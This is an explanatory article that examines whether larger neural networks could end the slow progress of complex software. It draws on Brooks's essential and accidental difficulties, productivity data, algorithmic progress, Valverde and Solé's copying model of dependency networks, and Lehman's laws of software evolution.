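# Could much larger artificial networks end the stagnation of complex software?

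## What does the hypothesis say?

The hypothesis is that artificial neural networks larger than today's could pass suddenly into a new state and so end the stagnation of complex software. A complex software system, such as an operating system or the software that runs a bank, has so many interacting parts that no one person understands the whole. Since the 1950s, hardware has improved exponentially, while the work of writing and changing complex software has, by many accounts, improved slowly. Some researchers who study technology as an evolving system, much as biologists study species, have pointed to this mismatch and to technologies that changed abruptly after long periods of little change. The hypothesis is based on these observations and on the recent growth of artificial neural networks.

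The hypothesis joins three claims:

1. Complex software stagnates. The cost, speed and reliability of making and changing it improve far more slowly than hardware does.
2. Neural networks above today's scale would jump to a new state, and not just go on improving steadily.
3. The jump would remove what holds software back.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If networks only improve steadily, they might still make complex software cheap over a number of years, without a sudden change. If they do jump, software could still be slow and costly to build, because the obstacle might be something a better network wouldn't remove, such as people's uncertainty about what they want a program to do. And if software has been improving briskly all along, there is no stagnation to end. If each claim had even odds and the three were independent, the whole hypothesis would have a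 one in eight chance of being true. They are probably not independent (a very large jump would make the third claim likelier), but the hypothesis still requires more than any one of its parts.

### Neural networks and their scale

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data and not from rules that a programmer wrote down. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who devised it in the 1940s as a simplified nerve cell. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, a comparison of living and artificial cognition, give its rule as follows:

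Sᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ Sⱼ(t) − θᵢ )

Sⱼ is the state of an incoming neuron, 1 if it fires and 0 if it rests. The weight ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and θᵢ is a threshold. The function σ equals 1 when the quantity in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by its weight, and fires if the total exceeds the threshold. With two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both inputs fire, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 0.5, either input is enough, which is OR. McCulloch and Pitts showed that any logic circuit can be built from such units.

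Today's networks mostly use smoother responses and stack their units in many layers. The weights and thresholds, called the network's parameters, are set by training. A program feeds the network examples and measures the error in its output. It then uses a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The networks that matter most for software are large language models, which are trained this way to predict text, including computer code.

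Scale means the size of a network together with the data and computation used to train it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. "Larger" can refer to any of these quantities, and developers often increase them together. A jump after such an increase would not by itself show which of them mattered, or whether a change in training method caused it.

### Jumps and steady growth

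The second claim requires a jump, which is easy to confuse with fast growth. Physicists call an abrupt change in the state of a whole system a phase transition. It happens when some quantity, such as temperature, passes a critical value. Water cooled from 20 degrees Celsius to 1 degree is still water, but it turns to ice if cooled a little further. A savings account at fixed interest, by contrast, grows steadily. The balance rises by more each year than the year before, but however large it becomes, the account never starts to behave differently.

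A discontinuity is an advance far above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the previous rate. If the record height for some kind of tower had risen by two metres a year, and the next tower beat the record by 100 metres, that would be a discontinuity of 50 years. The term applies whatever the cause of the advance. A builder with an enormous budget could produce a discontinuity even if there were no critical value. Conversely, a network might undergo a phase transition in its inner workings while the cost of software kept falling at the old pace.

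A change can also be more or less abrupt. A common smooth replacement for the all-or-nothing neuron is the function 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), where k sets the steepness. When k is 1, moving x from −1 to 1 raises the output from 0.27 to 0.73. When k is 10, the same move raises it from nearly 0 to nearly 1, with most of the change close to x = 0. The function is continuous in both cases. Anyone who predicts a jump in neural networks therefore has to say how narrow a range of scale it would occupy, or the prediction becomes hard to distinguish from one of rapid improvement.

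Phase transitions do occur in neural networks. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, studied the removal of weights from deep networks and found a sharp transition from cooperating units to disordered failure. This supports using the vocabulary of physics to describe neural networks, but a collapse when weights are removed gives little reason to expect a new ability when networks grow.

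There is also a route by which steady improvement in networks could produce sudden change in the way people make software. Researchers use the term punctuated change for long periods of little change broken by short bursts of rapid change. Valverde, Vidiella and Duran-Nebreda (2025), in *The Evolutionary Ecology of Software*, describe a model in which such bursts need no outside shock. People in the model prefer better practices but also imitate one another, so a new practice spreads only if its advantage Δz is large enough:

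Δz ≥ ((J − 1)/β) log N

J is the strength of imitation, β is how clearly people can see the payoff, and N is the number of people. Where imitation is strong (J above 1), a community of a million faces twice the barrier of a community of a thousand, because log N doubles. Small advances accumulate until together they exceed the barrier, and then practice changes quickly. If AI entered software development this way, the outcome might look just as the hypothesis predicts, but the second claim would still be false, because the jump would have happened among the programmers and not in the networks.

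### Two things called a network

In research on technology, "artificial network" can also mean the web of dependencies inside software. A dependency network is a map of a software system in which points represent parts, such as files, and links show which parts rely on which. Valverde and colleagues draw one for XFree86, a program that displays windows on a computer screen, using its code as of May 1993. Programmers create these links as they write the code, so the network has no weights to learn and needs no training.

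The hypothesis is mainly about learned neural networks, but the networks of dependencies between a program's parts may change state as well. Valverde and colleagues place real software at a critical point between a state in which the average number of links per part levels off and one in which every part ends up linked to every other. Crossing into the densely linked state would make a program harder to maintain, because a change to one file could disturb nearly all the rest. "Larger networks" may therefore refer to the proposed solution in one sentence and the problem in another, and a result about one kind of network does not apply to the other.

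### Where the idea comes from

The hypothesis draws largely on ideas from complexity researchers around Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde, both in Barcelona. One of their co-authors on *The evolutionary ecology of technological innovations* (2013) was Niles Eldredge, the palaeontologist who, together with Stephen Jay Gould, had argued in the 1970s that species change in bursts between long periods of stability. In 2014 the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research in New Mexico, held a workshop on major transitions in natural, synthetic and artificial evolution. In setting out its theme, Wolpert and Solé listed innovations such as the first cells, multicellular life, memory and language, and suggested that synthetic biology, robotics and new hardware might re-create some of these transitions.

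Valverde, who gave the workshop's talk on technology, defines a technological transition in *Major Transitions in Technological Evolution* (2014) as a time and place in which many new kinds of artefact or behaviour appeared together or in rapid succession. This defines a transition by its outcome and specifies no critical quantity, so it is closer to a discontinuity than to a phase transition.

The hypothesis owes most to *Major transitions in information technology* (Valverde, 2016), published two years later in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. According to its abstract, the value of information systems changes suddenly when people learn how to use the technology, when they accumulate a large amount of information, and when communities of practice create and exchange free information. On this account, gradual and discontinuous change coexist because hardware and software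 relate differently to complexity. Valverde suggests that sudden reorganisations depend on the high cost of maintaining and transmitting reliable information.

The pattern of sudden change alongside gradual change and the asymmetry between hardware and software come from *Major transitions in information technology*. The hypothesis adds the prediction about larger neural networks. The abstract mentions neither neural networks nor their size. Its closest idea is the accumulation of information, since training data is accumulated information, but Valverde does not make that inference there.

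The language of physics comes from Solé's *Synthetic transitions*, which proposes that major transitions, both natural and artificial, can be understood as phase transitions. Solé qualifies the comparison with "if correct". *The Natural Evolution of Computing*, a review of transitions in information technology, focuses more on society, treating software and hardware as symbiotic technologies with strong social dependencies. It explains the mix of gradual and punctuated change by the interplay of material and social factors. A 2025 comparison, *Transition Processes in Technological Systems*, likewise finds both steady progress and sudden change in biology and technology. It also stresses that engineers usually change things on purpose and that markets do the selecting, which weakens the parallel.

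The hypothesis specifies no critical size comparable to water's freezing point, only that the networks must be "larger than today's". A defender could therefore answer every result that shows only smooth change by asking for a still larger network. Testing the second claim requires examining how networks behaved at the sizes developers have already tried, and whether anything there points to a break at larger sizes.

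Valverde (2021) states the claim about stagnation more directly in *The long and winding road*, writing that software technology had not matched the exponential trend of hardware and still moved on "human timescales", so software had replaced the machine as the bottleneck in computing. *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) leaves the meaning of such a lull more open. Computing had gone through successive revolutions, from mainframes to personal computers to the Web, and the last was then about 25 years old. Either that history had stopped, or programming was in a long cycle with pressure for change building up. The second reading fits the hypothesis much better, but a quiet period is consistent with both.

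A blunt version of the claim that AI would lift the limits circulated in March 2023. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, Paul Kedrosky and Eric Norlin argued that software had been too complex and expensive for decades, that society had therefore produced too little of it, and that a collapse in its cost was about to release "a wave of innovation". Their argument depends only on a large enough fall in cost and doesn't require a phase transition.

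### Doubts from the same circle

Valverde's 2021 article, *The long and winding road*, does not draw that conclusion. It calls it "very unlikely" that artificial intelligence will replace whole communities of programmers without a full understanding of how humans program. Valverde submitted the article in November 2019, before language models had become everyday programming tools, so the forecast needs checking against what came later. The reasoning behind it is less dated, because writing code faster does not remove the two difficulties Valverde describes: users struggle to describe functions they have never used, and software parts, unlike Lego bricks, interact in unwanted ways that someone has to test for.

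In May 2022, Solé and Seoane wrote that "larger multilayered networks are not enough to get there," meaning to human-like intelligence or some comparable alternative. They thought the missing abilities included full language, revisiting the past and imagining futures, understanding other minds, and learning from others. They described existing AI systems as having plenty of computational power but little autonomy or social life. Closing the gap, they argued, would take "much more than cumulative innovations" and might require major evolutionary transitions, which they expected to come through machines that evolve, have bodies and interact, rather than through scale.

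This view dates from half a year before ChatGPT appeared. Solé and Seoane also judged that computer language processing was still very far from true language abilities. That judgement is less convincing now. By 2025 Valverde and colleagues were describing programmers who took their questions to language models and contributed less to the forums where they used to ask one another. Solé and Seoane were also writing about human-like intelligence, which repairing software may not require. A network with no body and no memory of its own past might still be able to repair a banking system, so the claim about software could be true even if they were right.

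In the circle's most recent work, Valverde and colleagues call language models a new layer of parasitism in software, because the models feed on code that people wrote. If programmers come to rely on them, and later models train on the output of earlier ones, common solutions could crowd out new ones. Their precedent is the Atari 2600 games console, whose games grew more repetitive as developers copied code, before the market crashed in 1983. The precedent is suggestive, but humans did that copying, so it cannot settle what a more capable network would do. Valverde and colleagues leave open whether language models will speed up the evolution of software or tip it into imitation, in which case larger networks would deepen the stagnation rather than end it, contrary to the hypothesis.

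## Have complex software systems stagnated?

Valverde's evidence that software stagnated before the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write, run and test code over many steps) is mostly a history of failed standards. Standards had worked well in other branches of engineering, and from the 1970s the US Department of Defense, which paid for a great deal of software, hoped to use them to cut its software costs.

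### Failed standards

Valverde recounts that the department published design rules for its software contractors in 1978. Programmers had to work from the whole system down to its parts, keep each part below a maximum size and use an approved language. They also had to avoid the GO TO instruction, which makes code hard to follow by having the program jump to another place in it. The rules matched the accepted idea of well-written software, but many programmers thought them obsolete and burdensome. By the 1990s the department had stopped trying to impose such standards by contract. McDonald (2010), in *From Art Form to Engineering Discipline?*, found that many developers resented the standards as an intrusion on their professional judgment. Valverde also objects that top-down design works only if people can plan a project in advance, and that a requirement they miss at the start is expensive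 to add later.

The department also tried to settle on one programming language. The total cost of its computer systems had risen by 51% between 1968 and 1973 even though hardware was getting much cheaper, according to the US National Research Council's review *Ada and Beyond* (1997). By a widely cited estimate, the department's programmers used at least 450 languages and dialects, which made it hard to move tools or people between projects. The department created Ada to replace these languages, but by the mid-1990s Ada accounted for only about 2% of computer applications in the United States.

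The National Research Council judged the 1995 version of Ada better than C, C++ and Java for critical systems that must respond in real time, and Ada was the most common language in mission-critical defence software. But the early compilers, the programs that translate Ada into machine instructions, were late, slow and expensive, and only 6 of the 53 leading American computer science programmes taught Ada. The council advised the Department of Defense to require Ada only in weapons and other warfighting software, as Nextgov reported in *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* (1996).

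CORBA, a standard of the 1990s, was meant to let components written in different languages exchange information through a common protocol, so that companies could assemble software from ready-made parts. The first specification, completed in 1991, provided neither portability nor interoperability, as Chappell complained in *The Trouble With CORBA* (1998). Henning's *The Rise and Fall of CORBA* (2006) traced its path from a technology for early adopters to relative obscurity. Web technologies displaced it, though Coatta's reply, *Corba*, disputed the common belief that they were technically better.

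All this is good evidence that a central authority could not standardise how people write software, but weaker evidence that software stagnated. If a contractor ignored the 1978 rules because a better method had come along, practice advanced even though the standard failed. C++ programmers eventually benefited from Ada's innovations without switching languages, and Valverde himself calls software interoperability, the first aim of standardisation, a great success.

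### Brooks's argument

The American computer scientist Frederick Brooks made a more general argument for expecting slow progress in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), which divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools and the machine, such as an awkward language or a long wait for computer time. (Brooks uses the word in Aristotle's sense, not to mean "by chance".) Essential difficulties are part of the task itself. Whatever language a payroll program is written in, someone has to work out what happens when an employee changes tax status mid-month.

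Brooks gave four reasons why essential difficulty persists. Software is complex because programmers merge parts that are alike, leaving only different ones. It has to conform to institutions and other systems whose rules are often arbitrary. Users keep wanting it changed. It is also invisible, and no single drawing can represent it the way a floor plan represents a building.

His prediction was precise. No single development, in technology or management, would by itself bring a tenfold improvement within a decade in productivity, reliability or simplicity. The reasoning behind it is a piece of arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of all effort that goes into accidental difficulties. A perfect tool that reduces this effort to nothing, and leaves the rest alone, multiplies productivity by

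1 / (1 − a)

If half the effort is accidental, a perfect tool would remove that half and double productivity. A tenfold gain requires at least nine-tenths of the effort to be accidental. Brooks thought that earlier advances had already removed much of the accidental effort. High-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, had by most accounts raised productivity at least fivefold.

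Nine years later, in *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* (1995), Brooks reviewed his prediction and concluded that it had held. He put the accidental share at about half or less, admitted that this was only his opinion, and noted that none of his critics had put it as high as nine-tenths. The computer scientist David Harel had objected that Brooks judged each remedy in isolation and allowed too little time. But Brooks had also forecast that the innovations of 1986 should together bring a tenfold gain, and by 1995 he thought this was, if anything, too optimistic. The estimates he collected included a threefold gain over ten years from structured methods in the business language COBOL (Capers Jones) and a fivefold gain from workstations and software tools (Ed Yourdon), while Tom DeMarco had seen no organisation achieve a tenfold gain.

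The arithmetic is sound, but nobody had measured *a*. The formula also holds essential effort fixed, although Brooks himself argued that clients cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried some versions of it. If so, making versions easier to build would reduce the essential work too, and a tool could save more effort than the formula allows.

Brooks also questioned comparing software with hardware, because he saw hardware as the anomaly. Its performance for a given price had improved a millionfold in 30 years, which no other technology had ever matched. Niklaus Wirth, in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), explained why software could not keep up. Hardware had become cheap mainly through better ways of duplicating designs, but software is all design and already costs almost nothing to duplicate, so it could not gain much in the same way. Almost every industry has improved far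 more slowly than hardware, so that alone does not show that software has stagnated.

### Slow programs and old languages

Wirth, a Swiss designer of programming languages, complained that "software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." This is now called Wirth's law, though he credited it to Reiser. Around 1970 an interactive text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory. By 1995 editors needed a hundred times as much to do what Wirth considered the same job. Intel's main family of processors had become 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, but he thought software had wasted much of the gain on features that customers did not need.

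Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, took up the complaint in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), where he described a "reverse Moore's law". Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Lanier's laptop of ten years earlier had indexed its files for searching in about an hour, but his new one, though faster in every respect, took all night. He blamed the many algorithms that take more than twice as long when the data doubles, disks that had grown faster than the connections to them, and large programs that carry old code whose parts fit together badly.

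These observations are about the efficiency of finished programs, which can fall while programming gets easier. High-level languages tend to use more memory and processor time, as the National Research Council noted, and faster hardware largely makes up for it. Some of the waste that annoyed Wirth therefore came from tools that made programmers more productive. Lanier's example also mixes two changes, since the laptop's much larger disk probably held far more to index. He admitted he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition, translation and the handling of large databases had all improved.

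Wirth offered Oberon as a counterexample to the idea that bloat saves labour. He and Jürg Gutknecht built this operating system, with its own compiler and editors, in three years, and its core took up less than 200 kilobytes. But they managed this partly by leaving out features such as icons and graphics, and the entire system was simple enough to explain in one book. Two excellent programmers can do a lot if they keep a system simple, but a bank or an air force often doesn't have that option.

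Around the start of 2021, the programmer Jonathan Edwards argued on his blog, Alarming Development, that progress in software technology had largely stalled in about 1996. Unix, C, SQL, the Web, Python and Java all came before then. He thought newer tools, such as Rails, Go, Rust and Docker, were useful but repackaged older ideas. He blamed the internet boom, which drew ambitious people into start-ups that had no time for research. He exempted machine learning as arguably a different kind of software, and later conceded that engineers had made substantial progress in scaling up web services.

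One reader objected in the comments, listing new research areas such as gradual typing, which lets programmers add type checks bit by bit to code written without them. The reader also complained that Edwards applied a double standard, dismissing new ideas because few people used them and widely used tools because their ideas were old. Edwards answered that he wanted "new ideas that improve practice". Another reader thought software should be judged by what users can do with it, and that this had plainly improved.

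The list is doubtful evidence of stagnation, even by Edwards's own test. He said Rails, a toolkit for building websites, greatly improved productivity by combining existing technologies, so old ideas can still improve practice. Programmers in 2021 did still depend on operating systems and languages from decades earlier, but a tool's age is a poor guide to how much work people get done with it.

### Measurements

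Records of actual projects should be better evidence than lists of languages, but the main series disagree. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity over Time* (2005), Premraj, Shepperd and colleagues analysed more than 600 projects that Finnish companies had carried out since 1978. They found a "quite pronounced" improvement in productivity, though a weaker one since the 1990s, with large differences between companies and business sectors. They warned that the projects were not a random sample. Brooks had said that software productivity would never double every two years. That pace would have multiplied it more than ten-thousandfold between 1978 and 2005, far more than "quite pronounced" suggests.

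QSM, which sells software measurement, has a larger collection, with over 10,000 IT projects completed since 1980. TechWell's *Long-Term Trends* (2015) reported that average schedules shortened from the mid-1980s, then stayed at ten to eleven months from 1995. It also reported that productivity had declined, which would be worse than stagnation.

The decline may be partly an illusion, because projects had been getting smaller and, in QSM's *An Analysis of Function Point Trends*, smaller projects delivered fewer function points per person-month. (A function point measures what a program does for its users, regardless of its lines of code.) This shift would lower the average even if every team worked as well as before. The ratio can also be misleading when projects are grouped by effort instead of size. When QSM grouped them this way, the biggest projects looked the least productive, partly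 because a project that goes badly takes more effort and so is counted among the big ones.

A more serious weakness of the series for studying complex software is that most of the projects are small. In QSM's function-point data, 61% of projects took 30 person-months or less, equivalent to five people working for six months. A project of that size may be a small change to a huge system, but it will seldom create a system that no one person understands. QSM's long series also covers only completed projects, so it leaves out those that companies abandoned.

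The National Research Council looked at large systems and reported that the cost of each unit of function rises with the size of the software, mainly because more people have to coordinate. If buyers ask for bigger systems every decade, the added difficulty could cancel the gains from better tools, and the cost per function would stay flat even as programmers improved. M. M. Lehman, who began studying the evolution of large programs in the late 1960s, described a related pattern within a single system. One of his laws, as worded in *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, is that an organisation's work rate tends to stay constant over the system's operational lifetime.

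Evidence on overruns and defects is even thinner. The council used a cost model to compare good and bad development processes for a program of 300,000 lines. In the model, a bad process often more than doubled the cost and left more than five times as many defects. In the data Brooks cited, Jones found that projects with schedule disasters tended to lack systematic quality control. Both results compare practices within a single period, so they cannot show whether software became more reliable from one decade to the next. The council considered the available data on programming languages too poor to support firm conclusions and relied on expert judgment instead.

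### Where software improved quickly

Some parts of computing that depend on human ingenuity improved as fast as hardware. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for improvements in algorithms, the step-by-step methods programs use to solve problems. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each for solving one precisely defined problem, such as putting a list in order.

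They measured progress by how the number of steps grows with *n*, the size of the input. Suppose an old method needs n² steps and a new one needs n log₂ n. For a thousand items the new method is about 100 times as fast. For a million items it is about 50,000 times as fast. The value of a better algorithm therefore depends heavily on how much data there is:

| Size of problem (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
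|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Improvement varied widely around the median. Nearly half the families barely improved at any problem size, in some cases because the known method was already the best possible. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone made an intractable problem manageable. For example, the naive way to find the best arrangement of a binary search tree, a structure for looking up data, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of items, n. Better methods had cut this to n³ before Donald Knuth reduced it to n² in 1971.

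Sherry and Thompson counted only exact methods and worst cases, and theoretical gains can disappear in practice. The fastest known ways to multiply matrices, for example, have so much overhead that nobody uses them. But in the 65% of algorithm families where Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps, the gains were nearly identical to the theoretical ones. Grace (2013) reached a compatible result with a different method in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, finding that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware in six areas of research. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias suggested that part of the algorithmic progress may itself be due to hardware, since faster machines let researchers try more ideas.

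So a sizeable part of software has kept pace with hardware. But an algorithm solves a problem that someone has already stated exactly, and nobody has done that for most of the problems in a complex system. A faster way to sort customers by name barely helps a bank that needs to change how its accounts, fraud checks and tax reports work together.

Reuse also made developers more productive. Brooks observed that *n* users of one program effectively multiply its developers' productivity by *n*. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer might pay another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s the buyer of a $50,000 machine couldn't afford that, so they bought a standard package and changed the office's procedures to fit it. Programmers gained from shared code too. Tools such as Visual Basic supplied ready-made windows, buttons and database links, which let small teams build small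 and medium-sized business applications very efficiently. But the National Research Council found that ready-made products were often no easy solution for large defence systems, because buyers had to integrate them and had no control over upgrades.

Meanwhile the market for software became vast. According to *Long-run electricity consumption in computing*, the world had roughly 30,000 computing devices in 1975 and close to 8 billion in 2022, growth of about 30% a year. The number of devices is a better guide to how many copies of programs are in use than to how many new programs are written. But with so many devices, an operating system can cost billions to develop and still cost each user very little, even if its programmers work no faster than their predecessors.

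### What stagnated

Progress lagged in reducing the human labour needed to specify, build, test and change each unit of function in large, purpose-built systems. "Stagnation" is still too strong a word if it means no progress, since Jones's threefold gain over ten years is about 12% a year. By comparison, Brooks estimated that hardware was improving perhaps a hundredfold per decade, or 58% a year. The evidence for even this narrower claim is mostly expert judgment, because the long-running data series consist largely of small projects. It is unclear whether complex software became more reliable.

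Algorithms for large problems improved, software came to cost less per user, small teams became more productive, and the total amount of software in use grew. An AI system that writes small applications cheaply or finds faster algorithms would therefore be speeding up improvements that were already under way. To end the stagnation of complex software, it would have to cut the labour of building and changing large systems about tenfold within a decade, without making them less reliable.

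## Why does software become harder to change as it grows?

A large program costs more to change than a small one partly because its parts rely on one another, so a programmer who changes one has to check others. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) cites estimates that maintaining and changing a program accounts for 50 to 90% of its total cost. Solé, Valverde and their colleagues have a mathematical account of how the links between parts accumulate.

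### The network inside a program

A hotel's booking program might have four files. The file *date* handles dates. *Price* relies on *date* because rooms cost more in summer, and *calendar* relies on it to show the free rooms. *Booking* relies on both *price* and *date*. This program's dependency network has four points and four links. A programmer can rewrite *booking* without affecting the other files, but a new date format in *date* could break the other three.

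Valverde and Solé, in *Logarithmic Growth Dynamics in Software Networks*, drew such maps automatically for programs in C and C++. The links can be found by searching the code for the keyword "include", which a file uses to name each file it relies on. In a version of XFree86 with 1,299 files, most files had few incoming links and a handful had very many. The share of files with k incoming links fell roughly as 1/k^γ, with γ at 1.97 for XFree86 and averaging 2.08 over the systems they studied. With an exponent of 2, files that 100 others rely on are a hundredth as common as files that ten others rely on. Outgoing links were spread much more evenly, and hardly any file relied on a great many others.

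### Growth by copying

*Evolving complexity* (Solé and Valverde, 2019) attributes this pattern, which no programmer intends, to tinkering, the biologist François Jacob's term for the way evolution builds new things out of whatever parts are already there. An engineer can in principle start afresh, but as a program grows, its programmers understand less of the whole, and it becomes safer to base a new file on an old one that works.

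Suppose the hotel now needs a file called *cancellation*, and the programmer makes it by copying and editing *booking*. The new file keeps the links to *price* and *date*, and gets a third link if it also calls *booking*. Four files now rely on *date*, though nobody decided to make it more important. Whenever someone copies a file that uses *date*, *date* gains another user, so the files with the most users gain new ones fastest.

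The model that Valverde and Solé applied to software came from Krapivsky and Redner, in *Log-Networks*, who were thinking of scientists copying references from each other's papers. The network grows by one part at a time:

1. The new part picks m existing parts at random as its targets.
2. It links to each target with probability p.
3. It copies each of a target's own outgoing links with probability q.

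Let N be the number of parts and L the number of links. The average part has L/N outgoing links, so each target adds p + q(L/N) links on average. With m targets, the total grows as

dL/dN = mp + mq(L/N)

Programmers care more about K = L/N, the number of links per part. Dividing through gives

dK/dN = [mp + (mq − 1)K] / N

The long-run growth of K depends on the product mq. A new part inherits, on average, mq times as many links as a typical existing part. If mq is below 1, the bracket shrinks as K rises, and K levels off at mp/(1 − mq). If mq equals 1, the term with K vanishes and K grows as mp log N (the natural logarithm). If mq is above 1, each addition to K speeds up the next, and K grows as a power of the program's size, N^(mq−1).

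The table starts from a single part and sets mp to 1:

| mq | Links per part at 1,000 parts | Links per part at 1 million parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1.5 | 61 | about 2,000 |

A programmer who builds each file from one old file and keeps half its links has an mq of 0.5. Building from two old files and keeping three-quarters of the links in each gives 1.5. The equation treats N as continuous, which makes the figures slightly too high: for the middle row, Krapivsky and Redner's exact count is about 6,486 links at 1,000 parts, or 6.5 per part. (The 2025 account by Valverde and colleagues prints mp as the quantity that separates the three regimes. This must be a slip, since the derivation gives mq, as does the 2019 article.)

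The model also reproduces the lopsided pattern of incoming links. When m, p and q are all 1, Krapivsky and Redner showed that a share 1/((k+1)(k+2)) of the parts have exactly k users. In a program of 1,000 parts, about 500 would then have no users and about ten would have 99 or more. For large k the share falls as 1/k², which is very close to what Valverde and Solé found in XFree86.

### Is real software at the critical point?

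The claim that real software is at the critical point, mq = 1, is based on 557 networks from the histories of seven projects, including XFree86, the database PostgreSQL and the file-sharing program eMule. The number of links followed the logarithmic curve well, apart from some fluctuations.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because Valverde and Solé assumed that mq was 1 and fitted only mp, getting values between 0.70 and 2.20. They also fitted the curve to a running total of links per file, which smooths out fluctuations. At the fitted rate, the number of files in XFree86 only slightly more than doubled in 11 years. Over such a short range, a logarithm is hard to distinguish from a small power of N. Krapivsky and Redner declined to draw a firm conclusion about the Internet from data covering a fourfold increase.

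Valverde and Solé's *Hierarchical Small-Worlds in Software Architecture* also compared 80 programs in C++ and Java and found that links grew as N^1.17, slightly above the critical value. At exactly that rate, links per part would more than triple between a thousand parts and a million, whereas logarithmic growth would only double them. But the study compared different programs at one moment, and its parts were classes (bundles of data and the code that handles them), not files. Real software is probably near the critical point, but nobody has shown that it is exactly there.

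If the number of links per part grows logarithmically with a program's size, growth makes software only somewhat harder to change. A program would have to become a thousand times larger for its links per part to double, and a doubling is small next to the gap between software and hardware. So this growth in links can explain only a modest part of the stagnation, unless the effort needed to make a change rises much faster than the number of links.

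### Tipping into a tangle

When a program crosses the critical point, the difficulty of changing it rises abruptly from mild to severe.

Size alone doesn't make software harder to change, though. With mq fixed at 0.9, a program can grow forever and never have more than 10mp links per part. The outcome depends on how many old files programmers draw on for a new one and how many of the inherited links they remove. These habits might change with size because, according to Solé and Valverde, programmers copy more as a system gets more complex. Coding agents that copy freely and remove few inherited links could have the same effect.

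The long-run behaviour changes abruptly at the critical point, but the damage builds up gradually as the program grows, so programmers also have time to notice the transition. Suppose a program with 1,000 parts and 6.9 links per part has been growing with mq at 1, and its programmers then let mq rise to 1.5. By the time it has 2,000 parts, it has 10.6 links per part instead of 7.6. At 10,000 parts, it has 26 instead of 9.

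Valverde and Solé's densest program would not be fully linked either, at least for a long time. The 2019 article describes the regime where mq is above 1 as ending in a fully connected web, but the formula makes links grow in proportion to N² only when mq reaches 2. In the bottom row of the table, the average part of the million-part program has about 2,000 links out of a possible 500,000, which would still make the program very hard to maintain.

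The transition also appears under other rules. *Densification and Structural Transitions in Networks that Grow by Node Copying* (Bhat, Krapivsky and colleagues, 2016) studies a version in which links have no direction, so a new part can copy a link from either end. The critical copying probability is then one half. Above it, two networks that grow by identical rules can end up with very different numbers of links, depending on their first few steps. If new parts can also link to the neighbours of neighbours, the network does become nearly complete.

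XFree86 went through something like this in 1998 and 1999, while its developers were adding a system for drawing three-dimensional graphics. From August 1998, the number of links grew at a pace Valverde and Solé describe as exponential. In July 1999, when the first public version of the new system came out, the number fell sharply as programmers removed links, and it soon returned to the logarithmic trend. This is only one case, and a big new feature would add links under any theory. But it suggests that a program can start to tangle and that its programmers can stop it through a redesign that takes a lot of work.

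### When modules stop being separate

Programmers limit tangles by dividing a program into modules, which are groups of parts with many links inside the group and few to the outside. The copying equation gives the number of links but not where they go. In *Hierarchical Small-Worlds in Software Architecture*, Valverde and Solé drew two networks with 11 parts and 18 links each. One had random links, and the other had three groups joined to each other by single links. A change in the second network is much more likely to stay inside the group where it starts.

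Valverde and Solé proposed that a few shortcuts between distant modules may be enough to let changes spread through the whole program, which they called the breakdown of modularity. They suggested that engineers watch for it by measuring the average number of steps between two parts, which falls as shortcuts appear. This measure may not work well, since in their own drawings the average was 1.92 steps in the random network and 2.0 in the modular one.

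Valverde (2017), in *Breakdown of Modularity in Complex Networks*, argues that more careful design sometimes can't prevent modularity from breaking down, using logic circuits small enough to search exhaustively. There are 256 logical functions of three yes-or-no inputs. For each one, Valverde took the circuit with the fewest gates and wires in total and scored how much more its links clustered into groups than they would by chance. The average score was about 0.2, and five functions scored close to zero.

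The majority function takes three inputs and outputs "yes" when at least two of them are "yes". Its smallest circuit is less modular than that of a function whose output differs for just one combination of inputs. This is because the majority function's answer depends on all three inputs together, so the work can't be divided into separate jobs. In such cases the interdependence comes from the task rather than from sloppy work, which makes it a form of what Brooks called essential difficulty.

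The result is exact for these circuits but only an analogy for software. Programmers often write extra code to keep modules separate. Valverde's circuits could not include extra parts for this purpose because they had to use as few gates and wires as possible.

Redesigns have had mixed results. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (Mens, 2016) reviews a study of the Mozilla web browser, in which a redesign reduced the number of links between modules, and the number stayed low even as the program grew. In three Java projects, however, simplifying the code inside classes moved complexity up to the level of packages, and simplifying the overall structure moved it back down into the classes.

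### Lehman's laws

Lehman described the same problem well before anyone drew these networks, by observing software from the outside. His laws of software evolution, first formulated in the early 1970s from a study of IBM's operating system OS/360, eventually numbered eight. They cover only programs that model some part of the real world, such as banking software. They exclude programs written to a fixed mathematical specification, which are either correct or not and do not need to evolve.

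According to the laws of software evolution, a program must keep changing and growing or its users become dissatisfied. As it changes, its complexity increases "unless work is performed to maintain or to reduce" it, as *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* words the law. Its quality also appears to decline unless its makers keep adapting it. Together, these laws imply that as users demand more functions, the program gains more links between its parts, and a growing share of the work goes into keeping it working.

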